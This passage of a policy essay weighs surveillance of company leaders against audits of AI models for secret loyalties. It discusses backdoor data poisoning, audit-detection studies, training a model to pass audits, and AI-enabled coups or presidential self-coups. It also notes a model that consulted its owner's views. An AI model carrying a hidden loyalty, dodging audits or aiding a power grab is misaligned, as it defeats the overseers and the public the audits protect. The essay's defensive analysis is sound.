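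In April 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi ordered a review to notify some of the people COINTELPRO had harmed, sometimes many years after the FBI acted. A stricter rule could require the agency to notify every target within a year of closing the file, unless a judge allowed a delay. A founder who had been a target would then have the evidence of injury that the plaintiffs in *Clapper* lacked.

An expiry date would make supporters defend the programme again, perhaps before a Congress with a different majority. But the law must also end collection on that date and require the agency to destroy its files on innocent people. Section 702 expired in June 2026, and the agencies are still collecting under it.

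Congress adopted only part of what the committee recommended. It passed FISA in 1978. In the late 1970s the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that it was working with the executive branch on a legislative charter for the intelligence agencies, but Congress never passed a comprehensive charter for the FBI. The bureau's domestic work stayed mostly under guidelines that any Attorney General could rewrite, and several Attorneys General rewrote them.

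### Watching systems instead of people

Even under good rules, an agency that watches people will hold files about them. Most proposals for preventing a company coup avoid this by examining AI models for secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that such a loyalty could serve either a foreign state or a company executive.

An audit for such a loyalty requires much more than questioning the model. Forethought's coup report says auditors should ideally see the model, its training data and training code, the code that generated the data, and the history of changes to the code. Planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques, which auditors could detect more easily in these records than in the finished model. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought suggests that the company's own staff do the deeper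 checks. This would work poorly if the suspect ran the company, because he would employ the people checking his work.

Companies would also divide development among several teams, so that nobody controlled every stage. A separate group would try to plant a hidden loyalty under realistic conditions to test whether the auditors could find it.

Auditors are not yet very good at finding hidden behaviours in AI models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right about 36 per cent of the time when the investigator could only chat with the model, and 58 per cent with the best additional tool. That tool helped much less with models that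 had learned the behaviour from example conversations than with those that had learned it from written descriptions.

These figures are only a rough guide to a real audit. The investigator was a small model and could not read the training data, so a better-equipped team might do better. But every model had something to find, so the results do not show how often an auditor would report a problem in a model that had none.

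Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who tested a model only from outside rarely detected a narrow loyalty, even when they knew whom it favoured. Inspecting the training data worked much better. Forethought, in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, judges that outside tests could probably catch a secret loyalty today. The kind of loyalty may explain the difference. A loyalty that appears in only a few situations gives an auditor little to find. One broad enough to help run a coup would affect more of the model's behaviour, though a more capable model might be better at concealing it.

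Inspecting the data requires the company to have kept all of it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a *backdoor* in models of various sizes. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. If a company had trained a model on a billion documents, including 250 malicious ones, an auditor who read a random million would have about a one in five chance of seeing any of the 250. Software could scan the whole set, but it would miss any malicious documents the company had deleted.

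Records of computing use would help most against large secret projects. Training a new model takes so much computing that an unexplained run should stand out. Adjusting an existing model takes far less, and researchers do it constantly, so a plotter could hide the work among ordinary experiments. Forethought therefore recommends that reviewers look for patterns across many sessions and compare them with each person's duties.

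Inspectors also need to know when to look. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes reporting rules for a government-run project, and these would also suit a company. Staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and whenever *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software, grew by a set multiple. If software efficiency improved ninefold a year, as in Stix and colleagues' fast scenario, a rule requiring a report at each doubling would trigger one about every four months, even without new chips.

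Reports like these protect outsiders only if someone outside the company sees them. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies prepare safety documents before using a system internally and share these with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could cover internal use in most of them. Regulators may therefore already have some power to demand this information, although a company could challenge that reading in court.

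### Applying the same oversight to the executive

An inspection system can also cover the government's use of AI, whereas wiretapping company leaders would leave the president's own systems unexamined. Several of Forethought's 2026 policy ideas apply to both companies and the government. Agencies would log how they use AI and preserve the logs as federal records, which officials cannot lawfully destroy at will. Software would automatically flag suspicious behaviour to a court like the FISA court or to a congressional committee. Congress would let national security staff report problems to it directly and give GAO more capacity to audit secret uses of AI.

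Forethought argues that AI could be easier to audit than human officials because it creates a record as it works. A president who asked a military AI to prepare plans for arresting politicians would leave evidence that a private conversation with Yeo In-hyung would not. But that evidence would help only if it reached someone outside the president's control. Companies often cannot check what the government does with their models, because contracts may forbid them to keep the data.

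The executive may also know more than its overseers. Under a recent executive order, parts of the government can get access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. Giving auditors who work for Congress the same early access would reduce this advantage.

### What each method would catch

An audit of an AI model could find a loyalty that someone had planted years before, or had planted without telling anyone. A wiretap would probably record nothing useful about either. Stored fingerprints of the model could show that someone had changed it after its final test, even if that person never mentioned the change on the phone.

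A wiretap could reveal things that an audit of the model would not. A chief executive might be recruiting an army officer, bribing an auditor, or planning to use an ordinary, obedient model for an illegal purpose. Plotters might also be using a system the auditors did not know existed. An audit could show that a model favoured the chief executive without showing who had arranged it or why.

Intention matters because a model can come to favour someone by accident. Kwon and colleagues mention a widely available model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This resembles reports from July 2025 that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions. xAI said the model had reasoned that it ought to follow the company's views. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts a loyalty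 as secret only if somebody created it intentionally and did not disclose it. An accidental loyalty would be poor evidence of a plot, but an inspector could still require the company to correct it.

### Following one report through two designs

Suppose an engineer reports that a chief executive has had a model secretly trained to obey him, and that the company is about to sell it to the Defense Department.

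In the first design, the report goes to an FBI unit that watches company leaders. Agents open a file on the chief executive and check his finances, travel and donations, none of which shows how the model was trained. They also interview his colleagues, and one of them warns him, which gives him time to delete the evidence. The FBI director also tells the president, because a hidden loyalty in a military system is a serious threat to national security.

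The president could stop the sale, which would be the proper response. If the company's chief executive funded the opposition, the president could instead leak the accusation before anyone had checked it. He could also keep it quiet and offer to ignore the loyalty in return for the model's help. That would combine a political organisation with an AI company, the pairing Rob Wiblin thought would have the best chance of seizing power. People outside the executive branch might not know that the engineer had reported anything.

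In the second design, Congress has banned hidden loyalties and created an inspection office whose head the president cannot dismiss at will. The engineer reports to that office. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests giving staff who raise concerns a representative who can argue their case while they remain anonymous. The office makes the company preserve the model, its training data and its logs before telling it why. Two auditors then examine them separately. The office can delay the sale for two weeks but needs a judge's approval to delay it longer.

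The Defense Department and staff from both parties on the relevant committees learn that inspectors are examining the model, but not whom the engineer accused. If the inspectors confirm the loyalty, the company must withdraw the model, and the FBI can take specific evidence to a judge. Agents might then need a wiretap to find out who was responsible, since somebody could have used the chief executive's account. The president would still learn of the danger but could not secretly bargain over it, because members of the other party would know too.

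A clean audit would leave some doubt. Suppose the engineer has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and the audit detects 58 per cent of disloyal models and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean ones. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model is disloyal falls only to about 4.5 per cent. An agency watching the chief executive could use that doubt to keep his file open for years. The inspectors could instead have the company rebuild the model from an earlier version under supervision. This might cost a lot, but nobody would have to read the chief executive's messages.

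People could also misuse the second design. A competitor could send a false report to delay a product launch, or a legislator could leak the inspection during an election campaign. The company might guess who the engineer was and dismiss them. However, the company would know about the inspection and could ask a judge to end it.

### Auditors who depend on the company

Auditors who need a company's business may not want to accuse its leader. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts. Congress could reduce this pressure by charging all frontier AI companies a fee and letting the inspection office choose the auditors. Finding auditors with no connection to the industry would be harder, because few people outside the leading companies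 have the skills.

The president could also influence auditors by controlling their budget or licences. Using two auditors who answer to different bodies would help, although each extra auditor would gain access to valuable secrets.

### Leaks and private information

Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" recommends giving several independent groups information about AI systems. Any of them could leak it, so each should receive only as much as its role requires. Legislators may need to know that a model can break into military networks, but they do not need the model itself or instructions for using it. Auditors need deeper access to check that the AI company's report is accurate and that the company has not removed anything important from it.

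A company's leaders could also learn the auditors' methods and train a model to pass the audits. Forethought's work on data poisoning raises the possibility that companies should keep some details of their audits within a small group. But if the head of the company can demand those details, the secrecy protects only against outsiders. The inspection office would need at least some tests of its own that it keeps secret from the company.

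Access logs can compromise privacy. A chief executive who uses the company's AI every day may have asked it about an illness, a divorce or a lawsuit against the government. An auditor who reads everything would see much of what a wiretap would collect. Congress could let auditors see that an account had changed a model or started a training run, but require a warrant before they read private conversations. The warrant requirement would protect innocent leaders, but it might hide a request for help with a coup. Software could search the conversations for such requests first, though it would sometimes flag a harmless question or a novelist's research.

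### Rules that a president can remove

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about plans to train models above a certain size and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the order the only binding federal regulation that had specifically targeted frontier AI development. According to Forethought's 2026 ideas, American policy on autonomous weapons is similarly fragile because it rests on a Defense Department directive that officials could withdraw at any time.

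A law would last longer, because a president would need Congress to repeal it. Forethought suggests adding AI rules to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass. It also argues that legislators have more incentive to oversee the executive when the opposition party controls Congress. But those bills need the president's signature, and Trump would have little reason to welcome limits on his own use of AI. He also dismissed inspectors general without giving the notice the law requires, so even a good law would depend on courts and officials willing to enforce it.

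Forethought's coup report says a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power. It says they are still likely to help, because some cannot be removed without another institution's consent, and the others would become harder to remove once people were used to them. Safeguards that do not depend on a current official probably have the best chance of surviving. For example, if several institutions already hold copies of a model's fingerprint, a president cannot withdraw them by dismissing one person.

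### Using anti-coup measures to install allies

A president who feared a company coup might think it safest to put his own supporters in charge of AI companies. He could demand seats on their boards or appoint loyal monitors, and describe this, perhaps sincerely, as protection against a takeover. But if he then controlled the most powerful AI, a self-coup would be easier, and his opponents would have more reason to try to take control first.

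The allies might also betray him. Park Chung-hee's own intelligence chief killed him, and a loyal supporter in charge of a frontier AI company would have far more power than that chief had.

Supporters of strong measures can point out that many European democracies restrict groups that try to destroy democracy, an approach known as defensive or militant democracy. Under Germany's constitution, only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban such parties, so the chancellor cannot outlaw a rival alone. The equivalent for AI would let the executive present evidence against a company's leader but leave the decision to a court.

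The powers of the overseers matter as much as who appoints them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with binding authority to approve the training of new models. Such a board could stop a dangerous project, but a president who filled it with allies could use it to punish a company that criticised him. Fixed terms, appointments by both parties and quick appeals to a judge would make this harder. Congress could also limit the board to blocking specific actions, so that it could not choose a company's next chief executive, or order the company to change whom a model obeys or to give board members access to its most powerful systems.
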